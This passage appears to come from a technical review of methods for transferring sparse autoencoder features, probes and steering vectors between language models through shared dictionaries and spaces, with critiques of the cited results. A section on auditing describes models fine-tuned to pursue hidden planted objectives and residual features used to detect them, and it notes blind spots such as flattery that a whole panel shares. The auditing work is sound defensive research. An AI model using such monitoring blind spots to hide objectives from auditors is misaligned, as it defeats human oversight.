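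But a transfer can fail even when the other model has the feature. Chen and colleagues' steering vector for Latvian, for example, never worked when they moved it from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B, although the smaller model's own vector often did. By the logic of the exclusivity score, Latvian would count as exclusive to the larger model, even though the smaller model has a direction for it that the map missed.

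The features that got the top score suggest the same problem. A random sample included Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and installing software on Ubuntu. It is hard to believe that the other model represents none of these. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a model's knowledge of a concept. But even their narrower claim, that the other model has no direct linear counterpart, doesn't follow if the map is poor.

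The score itself may also contain an error. The published formula adds the map's offset to the translated decoder vector, which breaks the steering rule and pushes the target model in the same irrelevant direction for every feature. In three of the five published examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits. The constant push might explain this repetition, but strong steering alone could also cause it.

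A successful transfer is therefore more informative than a failed one, because it shows that the other model has a direction with a similar effect. To interpret a failure, a researcher could build a steering vector directly in the other model, using texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. If a vector built in Qwen from texts about hiking trails makes Qwen talk about hiking trails, then Llama's hiking feature got the top score because the map failed.

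## One sparse dictionary for several models

Computing a crosscoder's features requires running every model it was trained on. This works for comparing models but is inconvenient for a team that monitors one deployed model and wants to reuse feature descriptions written for another. Such a team needs a shared dictionary, in which each model has its own encoder and decoder but feature 512 means the same thing in every model. Researchers have tried to build one by matching SAEs after training and by training one SAE on several models.

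### Matching separately trained SAEs

To match the features of two SAEs, a researcher runs both models on the same text, records every feature's activation at every token, and pairs each feature with the one in the other SAE that correlates with it most strongly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for several pairs of models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared activations token by token, so the models in each pair had to share a tokenizer.

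They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, but only 7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, their decoder vectors had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. But descriptions could be reused from one model to the other for only a minority of features. The small sample may be partly responsible, since the Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens, and a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear only about twice.

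In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched SAE features in Pythia-160M with those in a 130-million-parameter Mamba, a recurrent model like RWKV. On average, a Pythia feature's best match in Mamba had a correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. So most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 appeared even when both sets of SAEs were trained on the same model.

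Simple features also raise these averages considerably. The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features for a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark, while pairs of more abstract features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

### Why two SAEs disagree about the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

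Agreement was lower between larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Some features without a partner were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

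The unstable features of different runs spanned much the same part of the space. One SAE may divide that part up differently from another, just as we can describe a position on a map by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. Both descriptions are correct, but no direction in one exactly matches a direction in the other. This limits any method that pairs features one to one, however similar the models are.

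Better training may reduce the differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder's single pass with a separate optimization for each hidden state, which made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six standard SAE methods. However, two models' dictionaries would still need matching.

### Three designs for joint training

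Joint training avoids matching by giving each feature one number in all the models from the start. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design called USAE for image models. At each training step they pick one model, $i$, at random. Its encoder computes the feature activations, and every model's decoder tries to rebuild its own hidden state from them:

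$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^i_{\text{enc}}(h_i - b_i)\big), \qquad L = \sum_j \big\| h_j - W^j_{\text{dec}}\, z \big\|.$$

After training, each model's encoder works on its own, but two encoders may select different features for the same input. In tests on three image models, the hundred or so most important features were usually active in all three for the same input, but less important features were active together less often.

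Only 23–38% of USAE's features had a close match in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Seed instability could explain the low match rate equally well, since SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds also learn different features. Comparing two such SAEs of the same image model would have shown how much the seed contributes.

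*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses the same set of active features for all the models. Each model's encoder scores every feature, the scores are added across models, and the $k$ features with the highest totals become active in every model. Each model keeps its own activation values for those features. A cross-reconstruction loss also trains each model's activations to reconstruct the other models' hidden states.

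SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, adapts this idea to language models, whose hidden states can differ enormously in size. If $a_m$ is the list of model $m$'s feature scores, with negative scores set to zero, the active set is

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

Suppose model A scores three features $(3, 4, 0)$, model B scores them $(0, 300, 400)$, and only the feature with the highest total can be active. The raw totals are $(3, 304, 400)$, so the third feature is selected even though A gives it a score of zero. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The totals are then $(0.6, 1.4, 0.8)$, so the second feature, which both models use, is selected. In a test without this step, Gemma had 93% of the weight in selecting features, and Llama and OLMo had almost none.

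The normalization affects only the vote, so each model keeps its original activation sizes. SPARC instead scales every hidden state to length 1 before encoding it, which discards its size.

SharedSAE also has a cross-reconstruction loss, which measures how well one model's activations, rescaled to the size of the other's, rebuild the other's hidden states. In an early version without this loss, each model's activations still rebuilt its own hidden states almost as well, but the variance they explained in other models fell from 60% to 4%.

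In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's encoder selects the active features for all the models, which trains each encoder to work alone. When Gemma's encoder selected the features alone, they explained 73% of Gemma's variance with this training and only 16% without it.

### How joint selection creates agreement

Joint selection makes it easy to overestimate how much the models agree. Suppose a dictionary has two features, P and Q, and only one can be active on each token. The table shows the scores of P and Q in models A and B on four tokens.

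| Token | A's scores (P, Q) | B's scores (P, Q) | Total | Chosen together | Chosen by A alone | Chosen by B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1 | 4, 5 | 9, 6 | P | P | Q |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 1 | 9, 6 | P | Q | P |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 4 | 6, 9 | Q | Q | P |
| 4 | 5, 4 | 1, 5 | 6, 9 | Q | P | Q |

With joint selection, P's activations on the four tokens are 5, 4, 0, 0 in A and 4, 5, 0, 0 in B. Their correlation is 0.95, so P looks like one concept that both models represent. With separate selection, the activations are 5, 0, 0, 5 in A and 0, 5, 5, 0 in B, and the correlation is −1. The apparent agreement arose because joint selection put the zeros on the same tokens in both models. Normalizing the votes wouldn't help here, because it leads to the same selections.

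Some of SPARC's original results have this problem. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report that no feature was active in some models but never in others, which is almost guaranteed when every model is given the same active set. They also compared the labels of the images that most activated each feature in different models. The overlap was 0.80 with joint selection and 0.26 when each model selected its own features. But with joint selection, a feature's top images in every model could come only from the same set, the images for which it was selected in all the models at once.

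Testing each model's selection on its own avoids this problem. It also matches how a monitoring team would use the dictionary, since only one model would be running.

### Results on four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used 3.9 million matched text positions and a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 128 active per token. They also trained USAE and SPARC on the same data, along with a dedicated SAE for each model.

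The table gives averages over the four models. Recovered loss is 1 if replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions leaves the next-token loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as replacing them all with the average state. The correlations compare each feature's activations between models, and the table gives the median over features.

| System | Explained variance, chosen together | Explained variance, chosen alone | Recovered loss, chosen alone | Correlation, chosen together | Correlation, chosen alone |
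|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | n/a | 0.831 | 0.963 | n/a | 0.43 (matched afterwards) |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | n/a | 0.760 | 0.925 | n/a | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.937 | 0.000 |

SharedSAE keeps about 97% of the dedicated SAEs' explained variance. The recovered loss slightly overstates how close it is to them. Its reconstructions shifted the next-token probabilities by an average divergence of 0.330, compared with 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs. SharedSAE also has as many parameters as four dedicated SAEs, so it reduces the work of describing features but not of storing or training the dictionary.

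SPARC's low average comes mostly from Gemma. When active features were selected separately for each model, SPARC explained 25% of the variance for Gemma and 73–75% for the other three. These figures overstate SPARC's performance because the test restored each hidden state's true length, which SPARC discards. With a fixed length for each model, the average falls from 61.3% to 49.0%.

When SPARC selects active features jointly for all models, its correlation between models is higher than SharedSAE's, but the correlation falls to zero when SPARC selects features separately for each model. SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 between different models is high, given that post-hoc matching reached 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds.

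SPARC's models still select many of the same features, despite the median correlation of zero. On an average token, all four had 49 of their 128 chosen features in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used only 7,719 features when choosing alone, while OLMo used 31,097. Correlations for pairs that included Gemma therefore covered only a core of common features, and their medians were 0.74–0.77. In the other pairs, thousands of rarely active features outnumbered this core and pulled the median to zero. Training time also varied within the comparison. The correlations for SPARC and USAE come from versions trained for 8 and 32 passes over the data, respectively, while their reconstruction scores come from versions trained for 64.

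Features from one model can also be used to continue the computation in another. Ognev and colleagues determined the active features from one model alone, decoded them into a second model's hidden states with a fixed scale for each pair of models, and ran the second model's later layers. This recovered 94% of the loss on average, compared with 95–97% using the second model's own features. The test is convincing because the second model had no influence on which features were active.

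The SAE that Kim and colleagues trained in a shared space gave a similar overlap, with any two models having about 24 of their 32 active features in common.

### Do the descriptions transfer?

Ognev and colleagues tested whether a description written once works in every model. They had a language model describe 100 features, using the texts that most activated each feature across all the models together. They then automatically scored each description in each model. A measure called clarity shows whether text matching the description activates the feature.

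Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four. That average includes the models where they reached 0.9, so their average in the other models must be lower. When each model was scored separately, only 11% of SharedSAE's descriptions reached 0.9. The dedicated SAEs did no better (4–10%), so automatic description seems to be the main weakness.

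In another test, they chose 90 features and described each one separately from each model's top texts. The four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. An average feature would do worse, because they had picked features that all the models used and whose activations correlated well.

### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

SharedSAE can add a model after training without changing the existing features or their descriptions. The original models process text and jointly determine which features are active for each token. Training then adjusts only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases to rebuild its hidden states from those features. In half of the training steps, the new model alone determines the active features.

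Ognev and colleagues tested this by training the dictionary on three of their four models and then attaching the fourth. The dictionary explained 97–98% as much of the attached model's variance as a dedicated SAE that was apparently trained equally briefly, and 94–96% as much as the fully trained dedicated SAEs in the table above. The attached models' features correlated with those of the original models as strongly as in joint training, with a median correlation of 0.785. Each run took less than an hour on one GPU.

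The method also worked on models less like the original four. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a different developer, slightly exceeded the explained variance of their dedicated SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, reached 97%. But it reached only 43% when training never selected dictionary features from its hidden states alone, even though it did well when the features were selected from the original models' states. Testing only with joint selection would have hidden this failure.

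However, a frozen dictionary can't gain features. If the new model has a concept that the original models lacked, its decoder has to represent the concept by combining existing features or by changing what a rarely used one means. Either can happen even when explained variance is high.

### The same description, but not always the same effect

Two models can activate a feature on the same texts and still use it differently. Ognev and colleagues tested this by adding a feature's decoder vector to each model's hidden states and listing the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The actual agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counted only identical strings. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma but Chinese words with similar meanings in Qwen.

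They also steered all four models with 12 of the features. At a strength matching a strong natural activation, the share of responses containing the concept rose by 16–22 percentage points, while random features changed it by at most 4 points. Doubling the strength raised the effect to 30–42 points but made the text less coherent. Features for geology and for writing in capitals worked in all four models, but one that detected month names didn't steer any of them.

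These features therefore do partly the same thing in the models, but intervening on a feature may have different effects in two models even if the same description fits it in both. A stricter test would remove a feature from each model on the same text and compare which predictions get worse.

The dictionary is also unsuitable for counting concepts that only one model has. Ognev and colleagues found just 24 features that responded in a single model, but training favours shared features, as it does in a crosscoder. This bias could be worse when the models differ greatly in size, because the larger one may have many concepts that the others lack. SharedSAE's four original models are all base models with one to two billion parameters, and the main tests used English text and a layer about 85% of the way up each model.

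## Adding a new model to a fixed shared space

Researchers can build and label a shared space once, freeze it, and then attach each new model by fitting only the maps between that model and the space. Ognev and colleagues did this with a frozen dictionary. Probes and feature descriptions built on the space keep working for earlier models because the space and those models' maps don't change.

### Pairwise maps and one adapter pair per model

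Without a shared space, translating between $n$ models requires a separate map for every ordered pair, or $n(n-1)$ maps, which is 90 for ten models. With a shared space, each model needs only an encoder into the space and a decoder out of it, so ten models need 20 maps. To translate a hidden state from model A to model B, we apply A's encoder and then B's decoder. Adding an eleventh model would require 20 new pairwise maps without the shared space, but only one encoder and one decoder with it.

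Going through the shared space can lose information that a direct map from A to B could use, because the space may not hold everything the two models have in common. One of the ten models could also serve as a hub, with maps to and from each of the other nine (18 in all), but any concept the hub represented badly would be lost in transfers between the other models.

### The Universal Activation Bus

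Kim and colleagues call their shared space the Universal Activation Bus. It has 3,072 dimensions and connects the middle layers of four source models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They held back OLMo-2-7B to attach later. All five models had passed a screening test of how well their hidden states matched those of a reference model.

Each model's hidden states first go through a fixed normalization. It subtracts the mean $\mu_m$, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and whitens the result with a matrix $W_m$:

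$$N_m(h) = W_m\left(\frac{h - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right).$$

To keep the whitening from magnifying noise, Kim and colleagues add 1% of the average variance to each direction's variance before dividing by the square root of the sum. If the average variance is 1, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 is scaled up about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

A linear adapter, $A_m^{\text{enc}}$, maps the normalized state to 3,072 numbers, and a small nonlinear network that all the models share, $\Phi_{\text{in}}$, turns these into the shared code $z$. A second shared network and a second adapter convert the code back:

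$$E_m(h) = \Phi_{\text{in}}\big(A_m^{\text{enc}} N_m(h)\big), \qquad D_m(z) = N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\text{dec}}\, \Phi_{\text{out}}(z)\big).$$

Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{self}} + L_{\text{cross}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{match}}.$$

$L_{\text{self}}$ is the error after a model's state goes into the space and back. $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the error when one model's code is decoded into another model's state for the same text. Both are squared errors in normalized coordinates, so a model with large hidden states doesn't dominate. $L_{\text{match}}$ makes codes for the same text recognizable. For text $x_i$ in a batch of 4,096, it is

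$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i), z_n(x_i))/0.07\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i), z_n(x_j))/0.07\big)},$$

which is small only if model $m$'s code is much closer to model $n$'s code for the same text than to $n$'s codes for the other texts. Every pair of source models contributes, so the training cost grows with the square of the number of source models, even though the number of stored maps grows linearly.

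### Attaching OLMo

To attach OLMo, Kim and colleagues froze the shared networks and the source models' adapters. They then fitted OLMo's own two adapters on 100,000 text positions without labels, minimizing

$$L_{\text{self}} + \|E_{\text{OLMo}}(h) - c\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of the four source models' codes for the same text. The second term gives OLMo's encoder a fixed target, but it also penalizes OLMo for encoding anything that the source models don't represent.

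In searches between OLMo and the source models, the nearest code belonged to the right text 99.6–99.7% of the time on held-out text like the training data. On the texts about nine behaviours and topics, it did so 61–69% of the time. Training all five models together gave 64–71% on those texts, only two or three percentage points higher than freezing the space first. Ten thousand positions were enough for OLMo to reach 99.6% on held-out text like the training data.

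Reconstruction was less accurate. After being mapped into the shared space and back, OLMo's states kept 73% of their normalized variance, compared with 98–99% for the source models. Nearly all of this loss arises because the shared space has 3,072 dimensions and OLMo's states have 4,096. Whitening gives each direction roughly equal variance, so a linear code of that size can keep only about 3,072/4,096, or 75%, of the variance. The same calculation predicts 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Qwen3-14B, close to the measured 83% and 59%. The missing directions seem to matter little for prediction, since replacing OLMo's states with their reconstructions raised its next-token loss by only about 0.04.

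Kim and colleagues also translated one model's hidden state at the last token of a text and let another model's later layers predict the next token. This is easier than full stitching because the receiving model kept its own states for all the earlier tokens. The loss rose by at most 0.07 when a source model received the state, but by 0.27–0.38 when OLMo did. OLMo may have done worse because its decoder learned only from OLMo's own codes, while the source models' decoders also learned from one another's. This is a likelier cause than OLMo's greater width, to which Kim and colleagues connect the result, because OLMo's own states pass through the same 3,072 dimensions with little harm. Training OLMo's decoder on the source models' codes as well would test this explanation without changing the frozen space.

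### Reusing probes and an SAE

For each of the nine behaviours and topics, Kim and colleagues trained one shared probe on codes from all four source models. The shared probes' mean AUROC on those models was 0.966, about the same as for native probes (0.963). The shared probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo without refitting.

That average includes some easy tests. In five of the nine, the two classes come from different datasets or use different prompt formats. The toxicity test, for example, contrasts toxic online comments with news stories, so a probe could succeed by recognizing news. OLMo scored 0.98–1.00 on these five. It averaged 0.91 on the other four, where both classes come from the same dataset. Its lowest score was 0.85 for bias, where the source models scored 0.96–0.99. Only the source models had native probes, so the lower score could mean either that the transfer lost information about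 bias or that OLMo represents it less clearly.

The SAE trained in the shared space also works on OLMo, but less well than an SAE trained on OLMo itself (a native SAE). Replacing OLMo's states with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised next-token loss by 0.40, about three times the native SAE's 0.13. Kim and colleagues describe this as retaining 94% of the native SAE's utility, because their baseline is replacing the states with zeros, which raises the loss by about 4.5.

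### Borrowing an interpreter

A tool built for one model can also stay in that model's own space, with other models' states translated into it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interpreter in which one part describes a hidden state in ordinary language and another rebuilds the hidden state from that description. Kim and colleagues attached Qwen2.5-7B to the Bus, then passed other models' states through Qwen's decoder to a released version of the interpreter built for Qwen2.5-7B.

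They then trained a text classifier on the interpreter's descriptions of Qwen's own states to identify which of the nine sets a text came from. It was right 95.3% of the time on descriptions of Qwen's states, 88–94% on those of the source models' states and 84.9% on those of OLMo's (guessing gives 11.1%). The entire gap between OLMo and Qwen came from the sentiment set, which the classifier recognized in 6% of cases for OLMo and 100% for Qwen. On the other eight sets, both models averaged 94.8%.

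The probe in the shared space detected sentiment in OLMo with an AUROC of 0.968, so OLMo's codes contain information about sentiment. That information must have been lost, or described in unfamiliar terms, when the codes passed through Qwen's decoder and the interpreter. High accuracy here shows only that the descriptions convey the general kind of text. In some examples, names and other details differed between models.

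Kim and colleagues didn't test steering vectors, which have no fixed translation through nonlinear networks like these.

### Translating a model into a labelled dictionary

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 labelled features, as the fixed space. They ran Gemma and a new model on 500,000 short texts. For each text, they recorded the highest activation of each SAE feature and of each coordinate in the new model. This avoids having to match tokens between the models, but discards where in the text a concept appeared. They then fitted an orthogonal Procrustes map between the two sets of maxima.

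To find a concept such as chess, a researcher selects the features with relevant labels and translates them into a single vector in the new model. The vector can be used to rank texts, find individual neurons or steer the model. Puri and colleagues tested 100 random features by comparing the texts that each translated vector ranked highly with those that activated the original feature in Gemma. Across GPT-2, three Qwen models, Ministral-8B and five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.81–0.86. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.36–0.49, compared with 0.046 for chance. The vectors therefore keep much of the original meaning, but would raise many false alarms if used as monitors.

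Finding neurons appeared to work much better. Given texts that express a neuron's known description, the method ranked that neuron first almost every time, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 is perfect). But it searched only 454 neurons with reliable descriptions. Searching a full feed-forward layer, which has 14,336 neurons in this Llama model, would be harder.

Another experiment tested steering on ten concepts at five layers of Llama. Native vectors achieved 38% of the possible increase in responses that expressed the concept, translated vectors 32% and random vectors 2%. Each figure uses the steering strength that worked best for that vector, with no limit on side effects. The translated vectors in this comparison came from example texts run through Gemma, so the result doesn't show how well steering from labels alone compares with native steering.

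### One text decoder with a new adapter for each model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen language model, usually Qwen3-4B, as a decoder that answers questions about another model's hidden states. An adapter turns each hidden state into a series of vectors, which the decoder receives in place of token embeddings. The decoder never receives the original text.

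Training has two stages. The first trains the adapter so that the unchanged decoder can reproduce the text that produced the hidden state. The second trains the adapter and a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the decoder, to answer questions about the text. To attach another model, Zhao and colleagues freeze the decoder and its LoRA and train only a new adapter.

They tested this in two directions, scoring answers by their similarity in meaning to reference answers. With a LoRA trained on Llama-3.1-8B's states, a new adapter for Qwen3-4B scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 when they trained the LoRA for Qwen as well. With a LoRA trained on Qwen's states, a new adapter for Llama scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 when they trained the LoRA for Llama as well. Reusing the LoRA therefore lowered the score little or not at all. Their tests on Gemma and Yi models retrained the LoRA each time,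 so they don't show whether it can be reused for those models.

The decoder's answers are often wrong in detail, even without transfer. When it read Qwen3-4B's states after full training, two language-model judges rated 64–70% of its answers to factual questions at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% at least partly right about the details. For a news item about Syria moving its security forces within Lebanon, the decoder described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. The fitted decoder also did fairly well on classification questions without any hidden state, so success on those questions can come partly from guessing. An auditor could use the decoder to get a rough idea of the topic, but not to establish what a model knows.

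### Reference Feature Atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, build their fixed space from several models at once, much as a crosscoder does. From a pool of five models with 7–9 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo), they trained two dictionaries, or atlases. One used every model except Mistral, and the other every model except Qwen. Each atlas has 65,536 features, and its encoder $E$ reads the hidden states of all four models in its panel:

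$$z = E(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4).$$

To attach the model left out, they freeze the atlas and fit only a linear decoder, $D_*$, that predicts the model's hidden state $h_*$ from $z$. Whatever the prediction misses is the residual,

$$r = h_* - D_* z.$$

They train a second SAE on these residuals to find features that the atlas doesn't cover. The table compares each model's results when it was in the panel and when it was left out. The loss columns show how much next-token loss rises when the atlas's prediction replaces the hidden state.

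| Model | Explained variance, in panel | Explained variance, left out | Loss increase, in panel | Loss increase, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 27% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che take Qwen's large drop as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. But when any model is left out, the atlas no longer has features trained to rebuild it, and the encoder no longer receives its hidden state. Both changes also apply to Mistral, so they don't explain why Qwen fared so much worse. The difference could reflect unusual concepts in Qwen, but also its very large activations, which Wu and Che found hard to reconstruct even with Qwen in the panel.

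### The atlas does not read the new model

The atlas features depend only on the four panel models, which limits what the atlas can reveal about the new model's response to a particular prompt. $D_* z$ predicts the new model's state from what those four models computed. If someone fine-tuned the new model to react differently to the prompt and $D_*$ stayed the same, the atlas features would not change.

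Suppose the panel's phishing feature has an activation of 2 on a request for a scam email, and $D_*$ has learned to add 3 to one coordinate of the new model's hidden state for each unit of activation. The atlas then predicts a value of 6 for that coordinate. If the new model doesn't recognize the scam and the actual value is 0, the atlas still lists phishing as active. The error appears only in the residual, as −6, and the second SAE has to learn a feature for it that has no label from the atlas.

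A long column in the fitted decoder $D_*$ still shows that the new model's states tend to vary with the corresponding feature across the fitting text, and the column can serve as a steering vector. By steering with the columns for refusal features, Wu and Che raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, without causing any refusals on 100 harmless prompts. But telling whether the new model itself activates a feature on a given text also requires an encoder for that model, which SharedSAE fits.

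### Six planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to pursue three odd objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each of the six pairs of model and objective, they collected answers to prompts that elicited the objective and to matched control prompts. They then trained a small SAE on the residuals and ranked its features by how much more active they were on the elicited answers than on the control answers.

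A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six tests, with each of three random seeds. On Mistral, the highest-ranked relevant feature came 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder that paired Mistral with Llama. These baselines were not trained for Qwen.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of subtracting the atlas's prediction, because the training data also differed. In the reported example, 59% of the residual SAE's training tokens came from answers to prompts that elicited the objective, while the baselines were trained on 400 million tokens of apparently mostly general text. An ordinary SAE trained on the same few hundred answers, without the subtraction, would be a better control. The test also assumes that the auditor already knows which prompts elicit the behaviour, and finding those prompts is often the hardest part of uncovering a hidden objective.

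Pushing against the top six residual features while the model wrote its answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0% in all six cases. The rate on control prompts was 0% both before and during the intervention, so it doesn't show that the answers remained good. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

An atlas also can't reveal a problem that the whole panel shares, because its features will already cover the problem. If all four panel models flattered users, flattery in a fifth model would probably not appear in the residual.

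### What is frozen, fitted and run

The table gives the requirements for attaching and using a new model under each design.

| Design | Frozen | Fitted for the new model | Models that run at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Bus, shared probe or SAE | Shared networks, other models' adapters, tool | Normalization, encoder and decoder adapters | New model |
| Universal Activation Bus, borrowed interpreter | The same, plus Qwen2.5-7B's adapters and the interpreter | Normalization, encoder and decoder adapters | New model and interpreter |
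| Atlas-Alignment | Gemma's SAE and its labels | One Procrustes map | New model, once the concept is translated |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Text decoder and its LoRA | One adapter per layer | New model and text decoder |
| Reference Feature Atlases | Atlas encoder, panel decoders and labels | Linear decoder, plus an SAE for the residual | New model and all four panel models |

The last column matters most for continuous monitoring. A probe on the Bus adds two matrix multiplications and a small network to the deployed model, whereas an atlas requires running four more models on every text.

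The Bus needs the source models' codes when a new model joins, but a team could store the average codes and reuse them for every later model without running the source models again. At 16 bits per number, the average codes for 100,000 positions would take up about 0.6 gigabytes. A team using the atlas couldn't avoid running the panel in this way, because each new text needs new hidden states from the panel.

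## How similar two models must be

Kim and colleagues attached OLMo to their shared space with little trouble, but their screening test had already ruled out five other models. Many other successful transfers are between models in the same family. To predict whether translation will work for a new pair, we need to know what the two models must have in common, but theory specifies this precisely only for the last layer.

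### Linear identifiability

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) proved that, under certain conditions, two models learn representations that differ only by an invertible matrix. According to Gorbett and Jana, the conditions are matching architectures, training objectives and data distributions.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for the final hidden state of a language model, the one its output head reads. The head has a vector $u_y$ for each token $y$, and the log-odds of that token against some fixed token 0 are

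$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = (u_y - u_0) \cdot h(x).$$

Stack the differences $u_y - u_0$ as the rows of a matrix $U$. If models A and B give every token the same probability after every text, then $U_A h_A(x) = U_B h_B(x)$. As long as the columns of $U_B$ are linearly independent, it follows that

$$h_B(x) = (U_B^\top U_B)^{-1} U_B^\top U_A\, h_A(x).$$

The matrix in front of $h_A(x)$ is the same for every text, so one linear map translates every state exactly.

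Models from different families break most of these conditions. Their tokenizers differ, so the rows of $U_A$ and $U_B$ stand for different tokens. Their training data differ, so they predict different probabilities. If their widths differ too, no map between their hidden states can be invertible. The proof also doesn't cover models whose predictions are close but not equal. Their states could still differ greatly along directions that barely affect the output head's logits.

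The derivation also covers only the final state. Two models could make the same predictions with quite different middle layers, where researchers apply most probes and steering vectors.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

For the other layers, researchers often appeal to a broader conjecture. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images. One of their measures counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Two models that group items the same way score highly, even if they use different coordinates.

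Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged this evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. As Doshi and colleagues summarize it, the neighbour score depends on how many items the researcher compares. If only two texts in a small pool are about chess, both models will probably pick them as each other's neighbours. In a pool with a thousand chess texts, the nearest one depends on finer details, and the models may differ on those.

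CKA compares two models' tables of similarities between texts. Greater model width and depth can inflate its scores, according to *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who corrected for this and found that only the agreement about local neighbourhoods remained.

Neither problem fully explains the agreement between language models. When Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on different languages, CKA averaged 0.76 for correctly paired translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones, so inflation explains only a small part of the score. Murphy and Brostow used a corrected version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated states, and hidden states from different model families still scored 0.76 in late layers.

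### Similar geometry does not give shared coordinates

As in the quarter-turn example, a copied probe can fail even when inputs have exactly the same neighbours in both models. Doshi and colleagues used artificial languages to study when models also share coordinates. Each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Two languages share the rules for the upper, more abstract part of the tree but have different rules and symbols for the lower part. Small transformers trained on both languages gave a sentence and its translation similar neighbours, especially in the middle layers. So did two transformers trained separately, one on each language.

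They then trained a probe to read one of the shared symbols from sentences in one language and tested it on the other, within a single model. The probe worked on the other language only if the model's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, more training data made the geometry of the two languages more similar but barely improved the probe's performance on the other language. The amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text.

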